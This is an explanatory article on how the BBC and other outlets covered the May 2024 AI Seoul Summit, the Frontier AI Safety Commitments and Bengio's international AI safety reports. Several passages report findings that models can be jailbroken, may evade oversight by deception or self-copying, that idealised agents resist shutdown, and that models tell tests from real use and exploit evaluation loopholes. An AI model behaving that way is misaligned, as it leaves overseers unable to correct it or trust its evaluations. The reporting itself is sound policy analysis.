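# BBC News coverage of the AI Seoul Summit, May 2024

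## The summit and the BBC coverage that can be traced

The AI Seoul Summit was an intergovernmental meeting on artificial intelligence, co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom on 21 and 22 May 2024. It followed the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI and the participants agreed to keep meeting. Both summits dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. In Seoul, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, and sixteen companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

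How the BBC reported the summit is much harder to establish. Searches have found no BBC article or programme about it, only its coverage of related subjects from around the same time: an interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a dispute over a chatbot's voice, a podcast about ChatGPT and the announcement of a British general election.

### A smaller summit with a wider agenda

The leaders met by video link on 21 May, in a session chaired by President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The official programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), shows that the organisers planned to ask a limited number of participants how they were keeping the promises they had made at Bletchley. Ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, in sessions chaired by South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Britain's technology secretary,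 Michelle Donelan. The first session covered safety, including the work of the institutes and the interim scientific report that Yoshua Bengio had chaired. The second, on "sustainability and resilience", covered energy use, jobs, disinformation and bias.

South Korea's foreign ministry ran the AI Global Forum alongside the ministers' meeting. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, the forum was technically a separate conference but shared the summit's location and most of its participants. The hosts had kept the invitation list from the Bletchley summit and again invited China only to the ministers' part.

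The agenda had widened since Bletchley. In his opening speech, published by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Yoon welcomed the chance to extend the discussion to innovation and inclusivity. The law firm Freshfields explains inclusivity as the equitable sharing of AI's opportunities and benefits. Critics complained that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley distinctive, and CSIS conceded that the complaint had some merit. CSIS also described attendance as down and news coverage as "a bit lower", which it considered natural for an event billed as a mini summit. The news agency AP called it a "low-key follow-up". A video call also gives camera crews little to film. These accounts don't measure the BBC's own output, but they suggest that newsrooms in general were less interested in Seoul than in Bletchley.

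### What there was to report

Reporters who followed the summit from its preliminaries to its close had a good deal of paper to get through:

- 17 May: The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI came out. The trade association techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* confirms the date.
- 20 May: Britain's AI Safety Institute announced a San Francisco office, a partnership with its Canadian counterpart and the first detailed results of its model tests. On the same day twenty-five AI scientists argued in the journal Science that governments had done too little since Bletchley, and Yoon and Sunak published a joint article.
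- 21 May: Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the leaders' session, ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and a separate statement of intent on AI safety science, which founded the network of institutes.
- 22 May: Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Donelan announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks.

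The San Francisco office had the most obvious British angle. In the *Fourth progress report* (2024) of the UK AI Security Institute (renamed in February 2025), the institute's chair described a team that had grown from one AI researcher in government to more than thirty technical staff in under a year. In April the institute had run tests on publicly available models, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous behaviour. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, worked against the safeguards. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown*, a briefing from a firm that monitors Parliament, adds that the institute tested five models and that several showed knowledge of chemistry and biology similar to PhD level. None could finish longer and more complex tasks without human oversight.

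The leaders' two documents were a declaration and a statement of intent, which Dods confuses by giving the statement's title as the full title of the declaration. In the declaration, the broader of the two, the leaders endorsed international cooperation on AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". The statement of intent concerns the AI safety institutes. The UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* explains that under the statement, the institutes are to share information about models' capabilities, limits and risks, monitor particular safety incidents where they occur, and make their technical work compatible. Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore already had such bodies. South Korea and Canada had announced theirs, and the European Commission had suggested that its AI Office would play the same role for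 the EU.

At the ministers' meeting, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of possible risks: a model that meaningfully helps non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, and a model able to evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself autonomously. Governments had not yet set the thresholds, and the agreement included no numbers, bans or enforcement dates. They planned to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the next summit, in France.

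China had signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among the 27 signatories in Seoul, although it sent representatives of government, academia and companies and joined the ministers' discussions on safety. The British announcement mentions China's participation in the notes at the end but does not mention that China didn't sign.

A second company promise made confusion more likely. The Korea Times (2024) reported that fourteen companies at the parallel forum announced the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which was also voluntary and covered diversity and inclusion as well as safety. Eight companies, including Google, OpenAI and Samsung Electronics, signed both.

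### The competing news

Much of the rival AI news was about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), had announced their departures within hours of each other, after several other safety researchers had left. Leike gave his reasons on 17 May, the day the interim report appeared. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) described his complaint about the company's safety culture. By 20 May OpenAI had confirmed that it had disbanded its team on long-term risks, according to AFP's *South Korea, Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* (2024). This news was directly relevant to the summit because OpenAI was about to sign the company commitments there.

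The week before the summit, OpenAI had also released GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations. One of its voices, "Sky", sounded to many listeners like the actress Scarlett Johansson. The BBC received her statement of protest on the evening of 20 May, hours before the leaders' session. A film star's grievance against a named opponent made a more accessible news story than the summit's diplomacy.

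Sunak confirmed just after 17:00 British time on 22 May that the country would hold a general election on 4 July. In Seoul, eight hours ahead, it was past one in the morning and the ministers' meeting was over. Speculation about the election had probably begun to reduce British coverage of the summit earlier in the day, though. The BBC's *Rishi Sunak announces UK general election for Thursday 4 July* describes rumours from early that Wednesday morning and uncertainty through Prime Minister's Questions. During those hours, a London news desk would have been deciding what to do with the ministers' statement.

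Dods Political Intelligence judged that the election "unwittingly overshadowed" the summit. It wrongly has Sunak calling the election after a junior minister, Saqib Bhatti, reported to the Commons on Seoul on 23 May. DW's *UK's Rishi Sunak calls general election for July 4* (2024) dates the announcement to 22 May. The earlier date strengthens Dods's point, because when Bhatti described the agreements, the campaign had in effect begun and Parliament was due to stop sitting the next day.

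### The BBC items

Five BBC items have some connection with the summit, its subject or the news around it. The fullest on AI risk is an article by Faisal Islam, the BBC's economics editor, drawing on Hinton's interview with Newsnight, the BBC's late-evening current affairs programme. The BBC's own page has not been found, but the campaign site Basic Income Today carries the text under Islam's byline as *‘Godfather of AI’ says universal basic income is a good idea*. The same wording appears in The Namibian's *We’ll need universal basic income*. A Canadian basic income site reprints the opening paragraphs, also titled *We’ll need universal basic income*, and credits them to the BBC. These three matching copies are good evidence of what the BBC published.

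None of those copies has a date. The article must date from 20 May 2024 or earlier, because Tech Newsday's *Geoffrey Hinton, “Godfather of AI” warns of economic and social impact* (2024) discussed the interview that day. Islam does not mention the summit.

Two items survive as complete BBC pages. *Scarlett Johansson 'shocked' by AI chatbot imitation* (2024), from the summit's opening day, covers consent, copyright and the imitation of actors. It does not mention the Seoul meeting or the departures from OpenAI's safety team, although OpenAI signed the company commitments that day. The second item, the election report, does not mention AI.

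Only programme notices are available for the other two. The BBC World Service's *Why is ChatGPT so flirty?* describes an episode of the podcast What in the World about GPT-4o and unequal access to ChatGPT, with a 17-year-old student in Tanzania among the speakers. Global Player's *The Michelle Donelan One* advertises an interview by the BBC presenter Nick Robinson about "the UK's AI summit". That phrase fits Bletchley, which Britain hosted alone, far better than Seoul. The interview belongs in the inventory only so that nobody mistakes it for coverage of the Seoul summit.

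| Date | Programme or page | Journalist | Subject | Form available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 20 May 2024 | Newsnight interview and online article | Islam (article) | Hinton on jobs, basic income and AI risk | Article in full, republished; no recording |
| 21 May 2024 | BBC online | No byline | Johansson and OpenAI's "Sky" voice | Full text |
| 22 May 2024 | BBC online | No byline | UK general election | Full text |
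| Undated, soon after GPT-4o's release | What in the World, BBC World Service | Laura Cress | GPT-4o and access to ChatGPT | Notice only |
| Undated, probably around Bletchley | Interview with Michelle Donelan, on Global Player | Nick Robinson | "The UK's AI summit" | Notice only |

Searches found no BBC online articles on the summit and no items about it from Today, Radio 4's morning news programme; Tech Life, the World Service's technology programme; or BBC Korean, the Korean-language service. The searches did not include Newscast, the BBC's daily news podcast, or AI Decoded, its television programme on AI, so their absence from the table does not indicate whether they covered the summit.

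No BBC article from the summit was found, but the BBC may still have published one. A broadcaster of that size probably covered a summit that the British prime minister co-chaired, and a radio bulletin or short television report may leave no text for a search engine to find. Without a BBC report from the summit, nobody can say how the BBC described the company commitments or the interim report, whom it interviewed in Seoul, how prominently it placed the story, or whether it mentioned the missing Chinese signature. The two notices give the subject of a programme and, in some cases, the speakers, but not what they said.

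The surviving items are also not a fair sample. Islam's article is easy to find partly because supporters of a basic income copied it for what Hinton said about welfare. A BBC report on risk thresholds would have had no such group to preserve it.

Any coverage that does come to light can be judged against the BBC's duty of impartiality. Its Royal Charter requires it to provide impartial news, and its Editorial Guidelines define "due" impartiality as adequate and appropriate to the subject, the kind of output and the audience's likely expectations. The guidelines do not demand absolute neutrality on every question or equal time for each view. At Seoul, the practical test would have been how the BBC handled official claims. Many of the English-language announcements came from a co-host with an interest in the summit's success, and Donelan was crediting a "Bletchley Effect" for the results.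 Reporters could have set these claims against the Science paper, whose argument the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024) had publicised the day before the leaders met. Islam's article shows the ordinary practice on a smaller question. It reports Hinton's case for a basic income alongside critics' objection that the policy would be extremely costly and a government spokesman's reply that there were no plans to introduce one.

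## The safety commitments of sixteen companies

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics were from South Korea. The technology group G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute were from the United Arab Emirates. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

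Zhipu.ai was the least expected name, given that China's government did not sign the summit's intergovernmental agreements. Free Malaysia Today's *AI summit secures safety commitments from 16 companies* (2024) listed Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and Xiaomi among Zhipu.ai's backers. In *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*, Brookings analysts guessed that Beijing had approved the company's participation to test what would follow from letting leading Chinese firms sign.

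### What the companies promised

The policy archive AGORA has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes", which concern managing risk, accountability and transparency. Each company promised to publish, by the next summit in France, a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and what it will do about them.

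Most of the mechanism is in the five paragraphs on managing risk:

1. The company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
2. It sets risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It explains how it chose them, gives examples and monitors how close its models are to crossing them.
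3. It describes how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by guarding its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy.
4. If a model reaches a threshold, the company follows a procedure that it has laid down in advance. It continues only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
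5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all this.

A developer might set its threshold at meaningful help for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model gave such help, the developer could train the model to refuse, filter its answers, limit who had access and then test again. If the safeguards worked, it could release the model and still keep its promise. It would have to stop only if they kept failing. This example is hypothetical, because the signatories did not commit to any particular threshold, for biology or anything else.

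On accountability, the companies promised to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources, and to keep reviewing their internal governance. On transparency, they promised to publish how they were carrying out the commitments and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing risks. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

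The signatories also endorsed a list of existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images. Brookings considered the Seoul text less specific than companies' earlier voluntary commitments to the White House, citing red-teaming and watermarking as examples. The Seoul text does mention both, but only in a clause each. Brookings also observed, more convincingly, that the promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk was new.

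Each company would decide which risks were severe, where to set its thresholds and whether its safeguards were good enough. Governments could offer input on the thresholds "as appropriate" but had no veto. Outsiders were supposed to be able to check whether a model had crossed a threshold, but the commitments assigned nobody to do so. The commitments were voluntary by their own terms, with no penalties, inspections or complaints procedure. Companies could also change their approach if they publicly explained why.

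### From the text to the "kill switch"

The promise to stop was the most dramatic part of the announcement, but its wording varied. In the original text, companies commit, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. The body of the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, repeated that phrase almost exactly, but the summary at the top said the companies would not develop or deploy models "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated". The summary did not mention thresholds, or that each company would set its own.

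The government did not call the Seoul promises voluntary in its own words either. Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, used the word in endorsements printed lower down, which a reporter in a hurry might have missed.

News outlets varied in how much they added to the press release. The Jersey Evening Post followed it closely, opening with Sunak's claim of a "precedent for global standards on AI safety". It quoted no critics and did not mention that the commitments were voluntary. Free Malaysia Today, citing the government's statement, wrote that the firms had "voluntarily committed", which was more candid than the statement itself.

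American reporters preferred the metaphor of switching off a machine. In *AI companies make fresh safety promise at Seoul summit*, Kim and Chan wrote for AP that the voluntary promises included "pulling the plug" on cutting-edge systems if companies could not rein in the most extreme risks. In SecurityWeek's version of the AP story, companies "will have to hit the kill switch" in such cases, although the story also describes pledges of this kind as non-binding. CNBC used "kill switch" in the full headline of *Tech giants pledge AI safety commitments* (Browne, 2024). Fortune went furthest with *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’* (Sloan, 2024), whose full headline adds that the aim was to prevent "Terminator-style risks".

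The companies agreed to follow a decision procedure in which the company hoping to release a model would also decide whether to stop. Nobody in Seoul agreed to build a kill switch, which is normally a device for shutting down a machine that is already running. The text contains no explicit promise to switch off a model that the public is already using. A developer couldn't switch off a model whose weights anyone can download, and Meta, one of the signatories, had released Llama 3 in that form since the Bletchley summit.

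"Terminator-style" is misleading too, because the commitments cover severe risks in general, including deliberate misuse by people. Sloan's article was more careful than its headline. He quoted the clause in full and pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight and no specific thresholds. But his paraphrase said companies would halt development once a model passed a threshold, which omits the step where they try to reduce the risk and carry on. AP and CNBC included that step. The phrase does convey, as a milder one might not, that the companies promised to stop developing a dangerous model as well as to keep it off the market.

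The Korea Times made a different mistake by reporting that the companies would not develop highly advanced AI "that cannot be controlled by humans" if they could not mitigate the risks. The signatories did not single out loss of control, though a company might well choose it as one of its severe risks.

Searches found no BBC text on the commitments to compare with these reports. An accurate report could have covered the essentials in two sentences, saying that sixteen companies have volunteered to stop work on any model whose risks they cannot bring below limits they will set themselves, and that nobody can force them to stop.

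### Goodwill and precedent

Critics focused on that lack of force. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Euronews that "goodwill alone is not sufficient", and the institute's *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit* repeated the remark. TechRepublic's *4 Key Takeaways on AI Safety Standards and Regulations* included two more objections. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, had told the Guardian that it was "problematic" for companies to decide what is dangerous and then choose voluntarily how to respond. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, noted that there was no mention of consequences. Bennett's complaint is about a conflict of interest and Thacker's is about the lack of a penalty. Fixing one would not fix the other, since an independent body could set the thresholds and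 still have no power to punish a company that ignored them.

Some supporters agreed that the commitments were incomplete. In the government's press release, Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Hendrycks hoped that it would lay the foundation for "concrete domestic regulation".

For its article *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British government's technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. It also asked whether voluntary ones were enough, given Politico's report in April that three of the four developers that promised at Bletchley to open their models to pre-release testing had yet to do so. A spokesperson defended the agreements, saying that they "speak for themselves" and that, by including companies from the US, Europe, the UAE and China,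 the commitments "set a precedent for global standards on AI safety". The spokesperson did not give a date for legislation or mention the missing access.

The argument from precedent still has some merit. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge individual companies. Critics can measure a company against a published promise, and legislators can use it as a draft, but it is much less useful when the company decides that keeping it has become too expensive.

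### The February 2025 deadline

Three of the sixteen companies had published safety frameworks before the summit. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit. Magic, which had not signed the commitments in Seoul, followed in July.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened and the deadline fell, four more companies joined, bringing the total to twenty. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the additions without naming the companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, Magic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai.

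How many companies met the deadline depends on what counts as meeting it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, applied a strict test and announced on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Its announcement, reposted as Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), gives Anthropic the best grade, a B-, and six companies an F. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks and did not grade them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which came out in March, contains this count, the closest dated one to the deadline.

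Twelve was still the figure on a later list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*:

| Position on METR's list | Original signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for on-device AI) | None |
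| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) treats eight of the twenty as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories. Chinese participation had been one of the British government's main selling points in Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did find that a set of safety commitments by Chinese industry closely resembled the Seoul ones, with similar promises on red-teaming and transparency. This is some evidence that the Seoul wording set a precedent in China, but it does not show that companies there changed their practices.

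*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks and calculated that a company adopting every leading practice found among its peers would reach only 54%, three times the median score. It also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that companies should bring in independent reviewers, as Anthropic and G42 had already promised to do.

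Some companies left themselves exceptions in their safety frameworks. In its framework, as it stood at the deadline, Google warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do or what a safeguard costs.

### Anthropic's change of policy, and later pledges

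Anthropic had gone further than most by committing, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how this commitment worked and dates its replacement to 24 February 2026. In the new version of the policy, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

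Anthropic blamed competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, the company also cited the lack of effective regulation. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) emphasised new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on risk reports and external review. Many outsiders nevertheless thought the company had broken its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi.

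It is harder to say whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul promise. It explained its change publicly, as the commitments require, and signatories may revise their approach as the science develops. But competition is not a scientific development, and the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds does not depend on what rivals do. Nobody has the authority to settle the question. The episode still strongly supports Brakel's objection, because a company with one of the most developed frameworks concluded that it could not keep a promise to stop unilaterally, and cited the lack of regulation as one reason.

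The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, five months after the change. Two other Seoul signatories, xAI and Mistral AI, received failing grades, with Mistral in last place. The index covers much more than the Seoul commitments, so these grades do not measure compliance with them.

The government's argument has also gained support. GovAI says safety frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The frameworks began before Seoul, so the summit deserves only part of the credit, but these laws provide some of the regulation that Bengio and Hendrycks had asked for.

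Governments still seek voluntary pledges, though. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball covers in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the plan as a path towards self-regulation. That December, leading developers agreed to ten principles for responsible AI development after meeting King Charles III at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites a BBC article for the names of the signatories, who include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

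## The interim scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio

Governments and companies needed some agreement on what the severe risks were, and how good the evidence for them was, before they could set limits on them. At Bletchley, the countries present, the EU and the UN had agreed to support a scientific report on the subject. Michelle Donelan commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead it. CSIS describes a plan for an interim version for Seoul and a final one to follow. Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, as his model in his blog post *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. His team had about six months.

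### How the experts worked

Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) lists 75 contributing experts. A writing group of 16 had advice from 26 senior advisers and a panel of 32. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated one panel member, but they did not nominate the other contributors. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so it took part in the scientific work even though it did not sign the ministers' statement.

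The panel advised on the scope and commented on the full draft, but the writers had the final say over the content. Britain's AI Safety Institute hosted the government secretariat, and Bengio wrote that the government had agreed that the scientists would be completely independent. He kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest. The writers still cited company research and marked it with an asterisk in the references.

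The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI covers only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It considers only systems at least as capable as the leading models at the time, such as GPT-4 Turbo. It does not recommend policies or try to assess all of AI's benefits.

### The risks and the limits of safety methods

The experts sorted the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes phishing, in which fraudsters trick people into handing over passwords. The experts cited a 135% rise in "novel social engineering attacks" in a sample of email accounts between January and February 2023, when ChatGPT was spreading quickly. The report marks that figure with an asterisk to show that it comes from company research, and the timing alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused the rise.

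Malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. OpenAI had reported that its model GPT-4 scored around the top 10% in a simulated bar exam, and some lawyers were impressed enough to use it in their work. It gave them inaccurate citations, and they faced severe professional consequences. The model ranked substantially lower when researchers compared it with people who had passed the exam on their first attempt.

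Systemic risks come from widespread use of AI across a society or economy. After ChatGPT became widely used, for instance, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading lost work and income.

The evidence was much weaker for some of the most frightening risks. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that existing models made dangerous pathogens easier to obtain than the internet already did, though the experts could not rule out a larger threat from future models.

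The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI concluded that no safety method offered strong assurances against harm. Developers train a model instead of programming it line by line, and it can contain trillions of numbers whose workings even they cannot interpret. They mostly assess it by trying it on various inputs. These spot checks can miss hazards because a model may behave differently with other users or after someone modifies it. Red-teaming can show that a model is able to produce a dangerous answer, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or how much harm would follow.

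Training has weaknesses too. Developers often reward a chatbot for answers that people rate highly, but people may prefer agreement to accuracy. Several widely used chatbots sometimes matched a user's opinions regardless of the truth. In adversarial training, developers attack their own model and train it to resist those attacks. This works best against attacks the developers have thought of, and outsiders can typically find new ones with low to moderate effort.

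The experts compared this with nuclear power, where operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. Nobody had a reliable way to calculate such a figure for general-purpose AI. A few developers already used thresholds based on what their models could do, but the experts wanted more work on whether these kept risk acceptably low. Four days later, sixteen companies promised to set their own thresholds.

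### Where the experts disagreed

Most experts agreed that current models could write short programs and solve textbook maths problems but could not reliably avoid false statements. They disagreed about what the successes meant. Researchers have to infer what a model is capable of from its behaviour alone. A model that works through a problem step by step may be reasoning, or it may reach the right answer without having identified the underlying causes. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, but when researchers used finer scoring, they found that several had developed gradually.

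Forecasts of AI progress ranged from slow to extremely rapid because researchers disagreed about whether developers could keep improving AI by "scaling", or training models with more computing power and data. Computing power for training had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, some models at the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times as much as the largest published in 2023. Some researchers thought that continued scaling, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could produce AI that performed most cognitive tasks at a broadly human level. Others thought that current methods lacked essentials such as causal reasoning, and that progress would depend on breakthroughs nobody could predict.

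Loss of control meant a future in which society could no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they were clearly causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that the models of May 2024 could not cause this. For later systems, some considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

The available evidence was inconclusive. In mathematical models, many idealised agents resist being switched off, because shutdown would stop them from reaching their goals. But most of this research assumes randomly chosen goals, whereas developers have considerable influence over a real system's goals. More capable systems can find more ways to meet an objective as literally stated while defeating its purpose, but some recent ones had been easier to control because of better training. The experts had no agreed method for estimating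 the probability. They also disagreed about what society would do to reduce the risks, which is partly a political question.

### A difficult story to shorten

A newspaper could have cited the report's summary to support either "AI could escape human control, experts warn" or "AI could bring prosperity and new discoveries" as a headline. The first omits that experts disagreed about how likely this was and agreed that existing systems could not do it. The second drops the condition "if properly governed" and presents as a finding something the experts mentioned but did not set out to assess. Donelan came close to the second version in the UK government's press release when she said the report would "ensure" that people could capture AI's opportunities safely, an assurance the experts had not given.

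Stressing uncertainty can also mislead. Global News reported that experts "can't agree on the risk the technology poses", but the experts did agree that scams and biased outputs were already causing harm and that no known method could guarantee safety. The Independent's headline, *AI experts ‘uncertain’ on technology’s future, report says*, is safer because it applies the uncertainty to the future. A later Independent story, from the summit's opening, accurately set out the potential benefits and harms and all three areas of disagreement in a few lines.

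Searches found no BBC text about the interim report, so there is no BBC wording to compare with the experts' summary.

The advisory panel did not fully agree on the report's balance. Members could have their remaining objections printed, but only Ireland's Ciarán Seoighe did. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. He also considered it a significant omission that the report did not cover human rights assessments.

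### Bengio as chair and as campaigner

The Star's *World leaders must 'get serious' about AI and its risk, experts warn* (2024) gives the same account of the interim report as The Independent's story from the opening day. The Star's headline is a demand for action, but the interim report contained no policy recommendations. The demand is much closer to the Science paper of 20 May, whose first author was also Bengio.

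*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, first appeared in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang were among its co-authors and were also senior advisers to the interim report, so reporters saw several of the same names on two very different documents within a week.

Bengio chaired the interim report, which summarised evidence on behalf of people who disagreed with one another. He also co-wrote a paper in Science with 24 other scientists who shared his view and wanted governments to act on it. The University of Oxford called the Science paper an "expert consensus paper", but the consensus was among its authors, and the interim report had just documented how little consensus there was in the wider field.

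A scientist can reasonably chair a report and also argue for policy, provided that journalists make clear in which role he is speaking. Reporting that "the chair of the international report" wants faster action, without mentioning the Science paper, would make his personal opinion seem to have the backing of 75 experts. The interim report's disclaimer stated that the text did not represent the chair's own views.

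The separation between summarizing research and recommending policy was not perfect. In their conclusion, the experts invoked the precautionary principle and wrote of an "urgent need" to put resources into addressing the risks, though they did not recommend a specific policy. In his blog post, Bengio listed the findings, then urged societies to use their influence over AI's future as soon as possible.

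### The later editions

The full report came out on 29 January 2025, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The number of experts had risen to 96, and the panel had gained a nominee from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Companies could now review drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Zhipu.ai were among those that did. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) kept the three groups of risk but changed several findings:

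| Subject | Interim report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | No clear evidence that models helped more than the internet | In tests, a model sometimes planned production better than experts who had internet access |
| Cyber attacks | Models managed basic tasks but not long, multi-step ones | AI systems found and exploited some weaknesses on their own |
| Loss of control | Beyond current systems; some experts saw a "low-likelihood" future risk | Still beyond current systems; some experts saw a "modest-likelihood" risk within several years |

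After the biological tests, one company raised its risk rating for its best model from low to medium. Making a real weapon still required substantial resources and expertise. The experts reported modest advances in the abilities that an AI system would probably need to escape human control, including gaining unauthorised access to computers and evading oversight. They disagreed as much as before about how likely such a loss of control was.

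The report was partly out of date when it was published. Writing had finished on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI then released early results for a new model, o3, showing a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning. Bengio said he had until recently thought such a breakthrough out of reach, and he added a note asking readers to bear the new capabilities in mind. The episode illustrated what the experts called the "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk adopting useless measures if they act early and acting too late if they wait for proof.

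*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, was published in February 2026 and narrowed the subject to risks arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which brought it closer to Bletchley's agenda than to Seoul's wider one. The United States had nominated a panel member for both earlier versions but was not among the countries named in this one.

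In 2024 the experts worried that spot checks would miss dangerous behaviour. The 2026 edition reported that models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, so a good result might reveal little about how a model would behave after release. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. The experts were still unsure how fast AI would progress, and considered a plateau, steady improvement and dramatic acceleration all plausible up to 2030.

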